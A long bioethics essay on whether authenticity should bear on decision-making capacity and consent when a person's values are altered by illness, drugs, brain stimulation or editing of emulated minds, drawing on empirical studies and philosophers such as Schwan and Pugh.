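Sjöstrand and Juth (2014), in *Authenticity and psychiatric disorder*, started from interviews with patients with anorexia and examined several interpretations of authenticity. They concluded that the concept is "highly problematic" as a criterion for autonomous decisions in healthcare. Ahlin quotes their practical worry that someone would have to decide which patients are "inauthentic enough" to lose a right that others keep.

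They favour an account on which a desire is authentic if the person would accept it knowing where it came from, and they think even a preference formed by covert influence can pass this test. Beth might pass, and so might a patient with anorexia who still endorses her wish to be thin. Even a perfectly accurate test of this kind would therefore protect treatment refusals by some patients whom supporters of an authenticity condition most want to treat.

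Both writers later worked on a study of psychiatrists, *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* (Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues, 2015), which gives another reason to doubt that the concept of authenticity is needed. A patient may judge badly because of a belief that no evidence will change, as in Pugh's example of depression, and an assessor can treat this as a fault in the patient's beliefs. The assessor also doesn't need a theory of authenticity to recognise that a patient cannot control an impulse.

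These points reduce the number of cases in which authenticity matters, but some remain. Sjöstrand and colleagues mention the wish to stay severely underweight as a possible example of a fault that lies only in the patient's values. Authenticity can also be important even though it is hard to define. Someone whose priorities another person rewrote overnight has been wronged, even if no doctor can measure it. That is a good reason to investigate what happened to her, but a weak reason to make her right to decide depend on the result.

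### Where observers find the true self

In experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), people were more likely to say that someone's behaviour reflected his true self, meaning who he really is deep down, if they thought the behaviour was morally good. In a second study, liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the true self in a change towards liberal values, and less likely to see it in a change towards conservative ones.

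In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the studies with 803 Americans recruited online and found both results again. Peer Community in Registered Reports had accepted their research plan before they collected any data. The table gives each effect as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in answers a factor accounts for, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

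| Effect | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, when participants chose between "true self" and "surface self" | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good or bad change, when participants used a rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Lee and Feldman had suspected that the original study overestimated the effect of good and bad changes. The political effect was much larger in their replication, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and let participants describe themselves as independents. Participants' answers were only weakly related to what they thought society approved of, with most correlations between 0.07 and 0.30.

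Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, whose Christian convictions conflicted with his attraction to men. Knobe suggests that people who approve of homosexuality will tend to see this attraction as part of Pierpont's true self, while people who disapprove will point to his faith. He thinks the ordinary idea of a true self includes a judgement about which lives are worth living. If he is right, the participants were not misusing the idea, and training assessors to apply it more carefully would not remove that judgement.

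Morality also affects what people think makes someone who they are. Strohminger and Nichols reported in 2014 that people see moral character as essential to a person, and Lee and Feldman say that a later replication succeeded. Philosophers since Locke have emphasised memory, but Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) note that ordinary people emphasise morality as well.

Suppose a head injury makes a lifelong miser generous, and a similar injury makes a generous man miserly. Many observers would probably say that the injury had revealed the first man's real self and hidden the second's, although both changes had the same cause and happened equally fast.

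The participants in these experiments were members of the public who read short descriptions of strangers. A psychiatrist who has spent hours with a patient knows far more about her and may judge better, but both of them may share the same tendency. Lee and Feldman cite evidence that people see their own true selves as morally good. A woman who has recovered from anorexia might therefore say that her real self always wanted to recover, whether or not the illness had changed her values. She could still be right, but this tendency makes her account weaker evidence.

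White meant her test to protect patients from the majority's opinions, but those opinions will affect it if assessors treat the values they admire as the patient's real ones. An assessor who thinks that refusing a blood transfusion is terrible may doubt that the accountant's new faith is really his, while another Jehovah's Witness may think that it shows who he really is. Patients who want what most people want will seldom face such doubts.

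### Deciding for oneself and for other people

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 to imagine themselves, a best friend or a stranger called Robin at two times. Participants first stated whether they or their friend would want doctors to treat a fatal illness that developed after serious mental decline, while the researchers assigned Robin's preference at random. After a 30-second time-lapse video of nature, participants read that the person they were imagining was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and wanted the opposite.

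| Person imagined | Refused earlier, wants treatment now: follow the present wish | Same case: still the true self | Wanted treatment earlier, refuses now: follow the present wish | Same case: still the true self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 75% | 64% | 59% |
| Best friend | 77% | 70% | 63% | 62% |
| Participant | 59% | 51% | 54% | 53% |

Most participants followed the present wish in every case, but they were less willing to do so for themselves. About 41 per cent would have held their future selves to an earlier refusal, compared with 22 per cent who would have held a stranger to one. Participants were also less likely to think that they would still be their true selves than that someone else would, although the descriptions of mental decline were the same. Answers about best friends and strangers were similar.

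The stranger who now wanted treatment was generally happy, and the one who now refused it was generally depressed. Toomey and colleagues wrote the stories this way to keep them plausible, but as a result, either the wish or the mood could explain why participants were more likely to see the happy stranger as the true Robin. The study also involved only one medical decision, and the earlier preference was not in writing.

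Toomey and colleagues claim more than the results support when they say, in their commentary on Hawkins, that consistency with the true self seemed both necessary and sufficient for participants to respect a decision. When the earlier wish was for treatment, judgements about the true self were unrelated to the choices participants made for themselves or their friends. Where judgements and choices were related, participants may again have judged the true self to match the treatment they wanted.

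In *A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making* (2025), participants deciding for themselves more often said that they knew their true self directly. Those deciding for others relied more on rules of thumb, such as presuming that whatever a person says she wants is authentic, or that her wishes are more authentic if she formed them when her mind was clearer. In Robin's case these two rules give opposite answers. An assessor is always deciding about someone else, so she will probably need rules of this kind too.

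### Whether people think inauthentic consent counts

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether people think valid consent requires an autonomous decision or only the capacity to make one. In one of their stories, a doctor offers Marvin an elective ankle operation and he agrees. Depending on the version, he considers the risks and his own values, could do so but doesn't bother, or is incapable of doing so. Other participants read similar stories about agreeing to sex or to a police search.

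The 364 participants in the first study rated the validity of the consent from 1 to 7. The average was 5.98 when the person had decided carefully, 6.38 when he could have but did not, and 4.78 when he could not. A second study, with 384 participants, covered only the operation, and participants read that surgery was the wrong choice for Marvin. His specific failing was acting on impulse, giving in to his friends, ignoring available information or relying on a superstition. The average was 6.15 when Marvin was careful, 5.93 when he was careless and 5.21 when he lacked the ability to be careful.

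Participants recognised that the careless Marvin was not being true to himself, but did not think this made his consent significantly less valid. This fits the view that a person's right to decide depends on her abilities, not on whether she used them well. However, nobody had altered Marvin's values. The Marvin who lacked capacity could neither reason properly nor decide by his values, so the study cannot show which of these failings mattered more. Participants rated even this Marvin's consent above the midpoint of the scale, and every character in the stories said yes, so the results may not apply to a patient who refuses.

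### Psychiatrists and agreement between assessors

Sjöstrand and colleagues interviewed eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area, five specialists and three still in training, about patients whose capacity had been in doubt. None cited an established definition of capacity, but most of what they looked for matched the four abilities. Some also took a psychiatric patient's acceptance of treatment as a sign of capacity and tended to take a refusal as a sign of incapacity, but they regarded patients who refused treatment for physical illnesses as unwise but capable.

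When the interviewers asked directly, the psychiatrists usually said that a serious disorder does not by itself remove capacity. Sjöstrand and colleagues suggest that Swedish law may explain the inconsistency. It allows compulsory psychiatric treatment without a finding of incapacity, so doctors may confuse grounds for compulsory treatment with incapacity. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the psychiatrists were not judging authenticity. But if some doctors treat a refusal as a symptom when they are supposed to assess abilities, asking them which values are really the patient's would give them more room to do so.

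None of these studies tested whether two clinicians who interviewed the same patient would agree about which of her values were authentic. The agreement figures for the MacCAT-T cover only the four abilities. A study of authenticity would also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 patients, each calls the values of 80 authentic, and they agree about 70 patients. They then agree that the values of only five patients are inauthentic, and disagree about 30 patients. If each had assigned the same number of verdicts at random, they would have agreed about 68 patients on average.

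High agreement would not show that assessors can identify authentic values either, because assessors who share a moral outlook could all make the same mistake. A better study would recruit assessors who differ in religion and politics, and give them pairs of cases that differ only in the direction of the change. If they accepted a miser's new generosity as authentic but rejected a generous man's new meanness, they would be judging whether the values are good rather than whether they are authentic.

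### Evidence that depends less on the assessor's values

A dated record of what a patient said before anyone questioned her capacity cannot reflect the assessor's opinions, though the assessor still has to interpret it. Few patients leave a detailed record, although a stored copy of an emulation might provide one. But an earlier statement shows only that the patient once thought differently, not which of her values are authentic. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* makes a similar point about agreements in which a patient, while well, tells her doctors to override a later refusal. Supporters say that such a contract expresses her authentic desires, but the paper argues that it is hard to know which desires are authentic.

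Relatives can describe how a patient lived before she became ill, but they are no less likely than anyone else to assume that the values they approve of are her real ones. Toomey and colleagues report mixed results from earlier research on how well people predict what a patient would have wanted. Relatives may also have something to gain. The thrifty teacher's children, for example, would inherit less if he kept spending. An assessor would do better to ask them factual questions, such as when he last put money into his savings, than to ask whether he is still himself.

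The timing of a change is easier to agree on, because assessors with opposite politics can both see that a man's priorities shifted within a week of starting a new drug. Timing is less useful when an illness develops slowly or begins in adolescence. It can also mislead. The accountant might, by coincidence, have begun to study his new faith soon after starting treatment for high blood pressure.

A known cause is the best evidence of the four if doctors can identify it independently of the patient's values, as they can with a tumour or a brain stimulator. But as Ahlin Marceta accepts, even a certain cause is not enough to tell whether a value is authentic. It shows only how the value arose, and the surgeon's bereavement is as well established a cause as any tumour.

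Assessors can also be biased about when they look for a cause. A family delighted by a miser's new generosity is unlikely to ask for a brain scan, but the family of a generous man who turns mean may insist on one. Doctors would then find more causes behind unwelcome changes, even if they interpreted every scan fairly. A hospital could reduce this problem by asking every patient with a brain implant the same questions about their priorities before and after the operation.

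## Whether a person keeps the right to decide after their values are altered

Suppose a hospital questioned every patient with a brain implant and found that one woman had stopped caring about something she used to love. Her doctors would know that her values had changed, and roughly when, but they would still have to decide whether to respect her next refusal of treatment. Doctors are usually expected to respect a refusal because they must respect the patient's autonomy. Respecting autonomy can mean two things, though, and a change of values may affect only one of them.

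### Control and fit

Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* separates the two meanings with pairs of imaginary cases. In one pair, Pat and Chris each arrive at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Pat would agree to one if she were awake, while Chris, a Christian Scientist, would refuse. Schwan thinks the doctors should give Pat the blood and is inclined to think they should not give it to Chris. Neither patient has decided anything, so the difference must be that a transfusion fits what Pat cares about and conflicts with what Chris cares about.

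Sally and Hugo are late for a lunchtime talk, and a colleague who knows that both are on a low-carb diet offers to pick up their food. Sally asks for a salad and Hugo for a large filled roll. Even if they have the same deeper commitments, the colleague should buy Hugo the roll, because what he eats is up to him.

Schwan calls the first concern authenticity. A choice or outcome is authentic to the extent that it fits the person's deep commitments, such as her firm beliefs, strong desires and important aims. The second concern is sovereignty, which a person has over whatever is properly hers to control. Schwan takes that word from the philosopher David Enoch, who calls the first concern non-alienation. In 2011 Daniel Brudney and John Lantos, who call the two concerns authenticity and agency, asked which of them grounds a patient's right to choose. On one reading of their answer, authenticity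 is more basic, and control matters because it helps people pursue what they care about.

If that reading is right, the main reason for letting someone decide may no longer apply once her values are not her own, though it may still apply if control matters in itself.

Schwan argues that neither concern alone explains why capacity matters. If Chris were awake but lacked capacity because of a learning disability, he could be just as devoted to his faith, and a transfusion would conflict with it just as much. Dilara, who has moderate dementia, cannot understand the basics of any medical procedure. She refuses dialysis because she would like her blood to stay in her body. Schwan accepts that her doctors might be right to treat her anyway, but thinks her refusal gives them a reason not to. He also cites a 2011 analysis in which 68 per cent of people with learning disabilities lacked capacity,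 and doubts that all of them are unable to make autonomous decisions about their treatment.

On his view, capacity is evidence that the two concerns support the same choice. A patient who understands her situation and reasons well is likely to pick the option that fits her commitments, so following her decision will usually satisfy both concerns. But a patient with capacity may still choose against everything she cares about through weakness of will or a mistake in her reasoning.

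### What an altered person still has

Schwan's definition of authenticity does not cover how a person acquired her commitments or what to do when they have changed. Her right to decide after her values are altered therefore depends on whether doctors compare her choice with her present or former commitments. The table applies both comparisons to the thrifty teacher with a head injury and the accountant who became a Jehovah's Witness.

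| What happens | Does the person control it? | Does it fit his present commitments? | Does it fit his former ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors withhold blood from Chris while he is unconscious | No | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher is still thrifty but decides to buy a sports car | Yes | No | No |
| The teacher has lost his thrift and buys a sports car | Yes | Yes | No |
| The accountant refuses blood after his conversion | Yes | Yes | No |

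The answers are the same for the accountant and for the teacher who has lost his thrift. Anyone who thinks the accountant's new values are his own and the teacher's are not must add a condition about where values come from and find a way to check it.

A person's sovereignty more clearly survives the change. Schwan follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who counted a person's body, privacy, property and most important life decisions among the things that are hers to control. The list covers kinds of decision and does not depend on what the person is like. After someone has changed a woman's priorities, her knee is still hers, and nobody else has gained a better claim to decide about it.

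Schwan does not think sovereignty always takes priority, and he is unsure how to weigh it against authenticity when they conflict. But he notes that doctors normally defer to a patient with capacity even if they know her choice conflicts with her deep commitments. If she keeps the final say when she chooses against values she still holds, it is hard to see why someone whose values were altered should lose it for choosing against values she no longer holds. One possible answer is that the first patient made her own mistake, whereas someone else caused the altered person's choice.

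### Beth's refusal

Pugh rejects that answer in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020). His example is Beth, a philosopher whom brainwashers have given another philosopher's values. Suppose she learns that she will be paralysed unless she has brain surgery, which will probably lower her intelligence by the equivalent of five IQ points. Before the brainwashing, she would have cared far more about being able to move than about a slight loss of intelligence. Now she cares only about philosophy, and even a slight loss would be a disaster for her. Pugh thinks it is clear that she can refuse the surgery autonomously, although she did not arrange the change in values that led her to refuse.

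Pugh uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability to explain why people hesitate about Beth. An action is attributable to someone if it makes sense to judge her by it, as a person who has adopted certain ends. She is accountable for it if she also deserves some sanction. Pugh suggests that Beth's actions are attributable to her even if she is not accountable for them, and that autonomy requires only attributability. On his view, the brainwashing raises questions about blame and about whether she is still the same person, but neither question gives her doctors a reason to overrule her.

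One part of Pugh's theory fits this verdict awkwardly. He holds that a person's attitudes have the authority to speak for her because they extend over time and are relatively stable, but on the morning after the brainwashing, Beth's new attitudes are only a few hours old. If duration matters, Pugh needs to say how long she must have held them before her refusal counts. Her doctors could usually wait a few weeks and ask her again, but not in an emergency.

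Someone who accepts Pugh's verdict that Beth is autonomous can still hold that the brainwashers wronged her by changing her mind without her consent. A surgeon who corrected a sleeping man's squint without asking him would wrong him even if he saw better afterwards. In the same way, people have a right not to have their values rewritten, whether or not they can still govern themselves afterwards. Operating on Beth against her will would not undo that wrong, and it would be a second serious interference with her, this time by her doctors.

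### When someone gains from the new choice

One objection is that the brainwashers may have changed Beth to get the choice she now makes, in which case anyone who honours it helps to complete their plan. The strength of this objection depends on who gains and on what honouring the choice involves.

Suppose the researchers in the invented drug trial deliberately made the man care less about staying as he is so that he would not withdraw, and he continues. Accepting his consent rewards them and would encourage others to do the same. The critic is right that they should not be able to rely on his consent, but this does not show that he lacks capacity. If he did, someone else would decide about the trial for him, and might keep him in it. Doctors would also have the same reason to doubt his decision about an unrelated treatment whenever it depended on his new priorities, so he would lose control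 over part of his life because of what the researchers did to him.

It would be fairer to put the burden on the researchers, who would have to remove him from the trial, and let him keep the right to decide everything else. He would still lose something, because he now sincerely wants to help research, but he could volunteer for a study run by people who had no part in changing him.

Refusals of treatment are harder cases. Suppose a man who expects to inherit from his aunt has someone change her priorities, and she then refuses an operation that would save her life. A court could stop him from inheriting, but she would still die. Anyone who thinks the doctors should operate anyway needs a reason that concerns her. They could argue from authenticity, that she is rejecting a life she would have wanted to keep under her old values, or from welfare, that she would later be glad of the operation.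 The nephew's plot does not strengthen either argument.

In another version, a faulty device changes Beth's values and nobody gains from the change. She refuses the brain surgery. The device's maker has gone out of business, so overriding her refusal would not thwart or deter anyone. If her doctors operated, she would wake up able to walk, which she no longer cares about, and slightly worse at the one thing she does care about. Her former self would have approved of the surgery but is not there to benefit from it. As with the teacher's thrift, the answer could change if Beth's old values were likely to return.

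Many real cases would fall between these versions. In the original drug trial, nobody intended the drug to change the man's priorities, but the researchers still benefit when he agrees to continue. A rule that required proof of a bad motive would miss this case. A better rule would prevent people from relying on consent that depends on a change they caused, even unintentionally.

### Testing the consent and leaving capacity alone

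Such a rule would be a condition on valid consent, like the requirement that nobody has threatened or deceived the patient. Bromwich and Millum's condition that consent be voluntary already covers some people whose values have been altered, but not those altered by a drug's unexpected effect when the researcher neither coerced nor deceived them.

A condition on consent would be less drastic than a finding of incapacity, because it would apply only to one agreement with one party and would not give anyone else the power to decide. It would not allow forced treatment either, since doctors need valid consent before they operate, and finding a patient's refusal flawed does not mean the patient has consented.

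The condition would have to be narrow. Suppose consent based on altered values were never valid, and Beth asked for surgery for appendicitis. Her consent would not count, and nobody else could consent for her because she has capacity, so her surgeon could not lawfully operate. If the condition applied only to those who caused the change, her surgeon could accept her consent.

Even then, the rule would create a problem for doctors who treat patients with brain implants, because the team that implanted a device usually has to ask the patient whether to keep using it. In *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, Meier and DSa (2025) suggest that the team check the answer of a patient with a deep brain stimulator by turning the device off if it is on, or on if it is off. If the patient lacks capacity, this may restore it. If he has capacity, it can show whether he makes different choices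 with the device on and off. They want to revise consent procedures in a similar way for any intervention whose effects on the mind doctors can reverse within a clinically reasonable time.

The man in the drug trial would choose to continue while on the treatment, but would withdraw if he went back to weighing things as he did before. If researchers could rely only on consent he gave in both states, they would have to let him withdraw. The Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease chose stimulation and admission to a psychiatric hospital while he was not manic. If he made the same choice while manic, his doctors could be confident in it.

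Requiring a person's agreement in both states suits research better than treatment. When the two answers differ, a trial can lose a volunteer, but ending treatment could leave someone like the Dutch patient unable to get out of bed. His doctors would still learn from Meier and DSa's comparison that there is a conflict to discuss, even if they must settle it in some other way.

Comparing a patient's attitudes with stimulation on and off can also help when the cause of a change is uncertain. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) describes patients with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual after the procedure and others who reported more apathy. In his book, Pugh reports an argument by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues that there is very little evidence that stimulation causes such changes directly. Stimulation may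 unmask psychiatric symptoms that a patient already had, or the patient may have trouble adjusting socially once a long illness has eased. An attitude that grew out of months of adjustment should not disappear when a doctor switches the device off for an afternoon. Doctors can't use this check with Beth, because there is nothing to switch off.

### Giving up the concept of capacity

In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan argue against using capacity to settle who should decide. They imagine two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each have an infected toe and the same impaired abilities. Both refuse an amputation, partly because paranoia makes them distrust their doctors. Hansel has other illnesses, so if the infection spread to his blood again, it would almost certainly kill him. If Gretel's infection spread to her blood, her doctors could treat it. Fogal and Schwan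 think the doctors should overrule Hansel's refusal but respect Gretel's.

Usual practice requires greater ability when more is at stake, so Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. But the danger to Hansel does not make his decision any less autonomous than hers. Fogal and Schwan argue that a finding of incapacity hides the fact that the doctors are overruling him for his own good. They think this is sometimes justified, but that doctors should say openly that they are doing it and why.

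One proposal would replace capacity with a validated measure of how autonomous a decision is, using degrees instead of pass or fail. Doctors would weigh the result against the effects on the patient's well-being, any harm treatment might cause, and fairness. They would also consider how well each option fits the patient's values and commitments.

Fogal and Schwan's view seems well suited to altered people, because doctors could accept that a choice is fully under the patient's control and separately consider its conflict with the patient's former values. But Fogal and Schwan also allow for a level of autonomy, within reach of most adults, above which a patient's decision is in practice final. The man in the drug trial would reach that level, because the treatment did not affect his reasoning, so his doctors would never weigh the conflict. Requiring more ability for riskier choices would not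 help, because he would pass any test that most adults could pass.

Without such a level, doctors could weigh the conflict, but they could then weigh any patient's refusal in the same way. A lifelong Jehovah's Witness's refusal would hold up fairly well, since refusing blood fits everything he has believed. The accountant's might not, if his doctors gave more weight to his 50 years without religion than to his three months in the faith. Fogal and Schwan do not say whether a patient's values are the ones she has now or the ones she held before a change, and for people whose values have been altered, the result depends on which they mean.

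They also do not consider the law. An English doctor who stopped using the concept would still need to know whether a patient had capacity, because the Mental Capacity Act lets her override a refusal only if the patient lacks it.

### Helping an altered person decide

In supported decision-making, a person who has difficulty with a decision, often because of a cognitive disability, gets help from people she trusts but keeps the final say. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for disabled people to have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and supported decision-making is one way to make that possible. Supporters often help with facts and memory, for example by putting a consent form into plain language or writing down the options.

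Supporters can also help someone work out how her values bear on a decision. This is especially useful in research, where a study may offer volunteers no medical benefit and the main question is whether they care about its aims. A supporter might ask a woman with early dementia, who has always volunteered for studies, whether volunteering still matters to her or whether she would now rather spend more time with her family. If she gives one answer when she is tired and another when she is rested, the supporter can ask again before anyone acts on either answer.

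The man in the drug trial does not need help with reasoning, but a friend who knew him before the treatment and does not work for the researchers could remind him of what he used to say about staying as he was. This would probably not change his decision, but it would give him a chance to notice how much his values had changed. If the friend was wrong about him, he would lose only some time.

A supporter who preferred the old version of him could use every visit to try to bring it back. Reminding someone of his old values can easily become pressing them on him, and at some point the supporter has to accept his answer. The man could choose his supporter before the treatment begins, while his weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, and say how many times he wants to be asked.

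## Emulated people whose priorities are edited

The man in the drug trial could ask a friend to remember what he used to care about. An emulated person could save a complete copy of himself, which someone could later start up and question. But the same technology would let anyone with access to his software change what he cares about, perhaps overnight and without his noticing.

To make an emulation, scientists would scan a brain in fine detail and build a software model of it. The model would have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, according to Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022). If the emulation worked, a woman who loves her garden would have an emulation that loved it too, and for the same reasons.

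Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a woman's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. If the woman's daughter asked it whether her mother would have agreed to an operation, she would get a plausible guess.

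### How far brain emulation has come

No emulated person exists, and neither does a faithful emulation of a fly. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains and of a worm with 302 neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded the individual electrical pulses of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Simulations have approached the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons. According to Bradley and Saad's 2025 preprint, *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, one model of the cerebellum had about 68 billion neurons and ran 600 times slower than real time.

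A startup called Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model is based on a 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new link to the body. After a new fly connectome came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strong or fast they are. In the simplest working model, all neurons have the same properties.

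Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a model is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a worm's connectome to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked much like a fly, though the combination was biologically meaningless. An emulated person could likewise talk convincingly about her values even if they were not those of the person she was copied from.

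Estimates of when human emulation will arrive are guesses. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not the next few years. It describes a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the tracing of neurons. Newer methods might do it in about five years for $100 million.

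Brain models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the action of signalling chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. These chemicals affect mood and motivation, so an emulation without them might preserve a person's memories but change her priorities even before anyone edited them.

### Who could change an emulation's values

Sandberg warns that an emulation's mental states could be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Chomanski compares this with a hidden implant that lets one person easily alter another's personality, intelligence and moods. He thinks bringing a child into the world with such an implant could be permissible if whoever controlled it could always be trusted to act justly, but would clearly be wrong in a world of selfish and cruel people. He concludes that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing good institutions, and he prefers several competing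 ones to a single central authority.

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg also raises questions about consent. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so agreeing to it would be like agreeing to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. He asks whether a contract would bind both copies if one party were copied. It is also an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace the copy that suffers. Current rules on self-experimentation forbid this, but Sandberg notes that ideas about acceptable risk have changed before.

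In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a reporter covering one of Sandberg's talks proposed a list of rights for emulations, including the right not to have one's source code manipulated against one's will. That wording would not prohibit an edit that also made the person glad of it, because the edit would then agree with her new will. The right would have to refer to what she wanted before the edit.

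Bradley and Saad describe such an editor, an imaginary company called OpenMind that builds an emulation named Emma and shapes her goals until she is safe and useful. Emma is a blend of thousands of people's scans, so she did not start with any single person's values. Whenever her overseers see a pattern of thought they dislike, software adjusts her until it disappears, while leaving the traits they want. It does this partly by repeatedly attaching stress, anxiety or fear to the unwanted thoughts. Emma comes to hold her new values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. OpenMind also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

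Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing and count it among ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. They doubt that her consent could justify the company's conduct. The process that engineered her consent would have started before she gave it, and she could not give informed consent while the company was deceiving her about her situation. They would also demand stronger evidence of consent than usual when something is harmful and mainly benefits others, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. And because Emma's psychology keeps changing, her agreement at one stage would not guarantee her agreement at the next.

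They do not discuss tests of capacity, but Emma would probably pass one by the time the company released her. She reasons as well as an ordinary adult, and her choices follow from what she cares about.

### Whether an editor could change only a value

In the drug trial, the man's values were two numbers, and the treatment changed only those. Nobody knows whether a brain stores values in a form that an editor could change so precisely. Bradley and Saad compare the problem with keeping someone out of one psychological state without changing the rest of her mind. They add that engineers find it hard to change a language model's behaviour in one narrow area.

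Editing an emulated person's priorities might also change their reasoning. People notice what they care about, so a volunteer edited to care more about research might read the study's newsletter closely and skim the warnings. Dopamine is involved in both motivation and learning from rewards, so an edit that used it to make research more appealing might also change what she learned from a bad day in the study. If an editor weakened her concern for privacy by dulling the fear she feels when she imagines strangers reading her thoughts, she might also come to think a leak was less likely. None of the patients with anorexia, brain injuries or implants clearly changed only in what they cared about.

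In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene describe a trade-off between how well an emulation performs and the cost of collecting data for it and running it. If builders saved money by merging processes that are separate in the brain, it would be harder to change one without affecting the others.

Even if an editor altered one weight and nothing else, the volunteer would spend the following month noticing different things and talking to different people, and some of her beliefs would change as a result. The same happens to anyone who takes up politics or has a child. An edit that made her misjudge risks five minutes later would have damaged her judgement, whereas a gradual change in her interests is an ordinary effect of caring about something new. An assessor would have to test her soon after the edit to tell the two apart.

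The best test would use a factual question whose answer should not depend on values. The assessor could give the edited volunteer and an unedited copy the same documents and ask each how likely it is that the study's recordings will leak within five years. If the copy says 20 per cent and the volunteer says 5 per cent, the edit has probably affected her judgement of risk. The assessor could then look for a failure of appreciation without asking whose values are authentic. The questions should be about the study itself, since general puzzles could miss a fault limited to one topic, as they may in people with anorexia.

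The method of editing matters too. If an editor attached fear to the thought of leaving a study, as OpenMind does with Emma's unwanted thoughts, the volunteer might still care about privacy just as much but be too frightened to leave. She would resemble Harcarik and colleagues' patient who wanted an injection but was terrified of needles, and their test could detect that fear was stopping her.

An edit with no side effects may be impossible, but an editor could come close enough that no available test would find any. The cases below therefore assume that the edit works exactly as intended.

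### Four edits to one research participant

Irena is an emulation of a retired archivist. She has joined a two-year study in which researchers record everything she thinks and feels. She wants to help research but also values her privacy, and after six months she is about to leave. The researchers then edit her so that she gives more importance to helping research. A week later, they ask whether she wants to continue, and she says yes. The edit could take four forms.

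- **Reweighted.** The team secretly changes the weight and nothing else. Irena still thinks that her privacy ought to come first, and she is uneasy about saying yes, but she could leave if she made up her mind to.
- **Endorsed.** The team secretly changes the weight and also her opinion of it. She now believes that research deserves this importance and is glad that she cares about it so much.
- **Locked.** The team also makes the endorsed value impossible to resist or revise. No argument or experience could weaken it, and she could not leave even if she decided to.
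- **Requested.** Irena asked for the endorsed edit before she joined, because she had wished for years that she were more public-spirited. The team told her that it would probably make her want to stay. She can still resist the value and revise it.

The table applies each account to Irena's consent to continue. "Yes" means the account gives no reason to set her consent aside. An asterisk marks a verdict that the authors did not reach themselves. The two verdicts without an asterisk are Pugh's about Beth and Kiener and Douglas's about Victor, whose cases are close to Irena's.

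| Account | Reweighted | Endorsed | Locked | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four abilities model | Yes*: her choice follows from her weights | Yes*: her choice follows from her weights | Yes*: she can still explain and justify her choice | Yes*: her choice follows from her weights |
| Pathological values (Tan and colleagues) | Yes*: no disorder caused the change | Yes*: no disorder caused the change | Yes*: no disorder caused the change | Yes*: no disorder caused the change |
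| Compelled values (Mele) | Yes*: she can weaken the value | Yes*: she can weaken the value | Unclear*: she cannot shed the value, but she already cared about research | Yes*: she arranged the edit |
| Origin and consent (Kiener and Douglas) | Not yet*: the edit changed the values behind her consent | Not yet: the edit changed the values behind her consent | Not yet*: she also cannot resist the value | Perhaps*: she could have said in advance how to treat her later consent |
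| Endorsement and coherence (Pugh) | No*: she does not want this value to move her | Yes: she endorses it and it fits her other attitudes | Unclear*: no evidence could change her belief that research is worth it | Yes*: she endorses it and wanted it beforehand |
| Long-held values (White) | Unclear*: the value is old but its weight is new | Unclear*: the value is old but its weight is new | Unclear*: the value is old but its weight is new | Probably*: she had wanted the change for years |
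| Life story (Toomey) | No*: nothing in her life explains the change | No*: nothing in her life explains the change | No*: nothing in her life explains the change | Yes*: her own request explains it |
| Ability to value (Harcarik and colleagues) | Unclear*: she may be failing to act on her own judgement | Yes*: she can reason with her values and act on them | Probably not*: she could not act on a decision to leave | Yes*: she can reason with her values and act on them |
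| Non-tyranny (Gough) | Yes*: she can resist the value | Yes*: she can resist the value | No*: she cannot resist the value | Yes*: she can resist the value |
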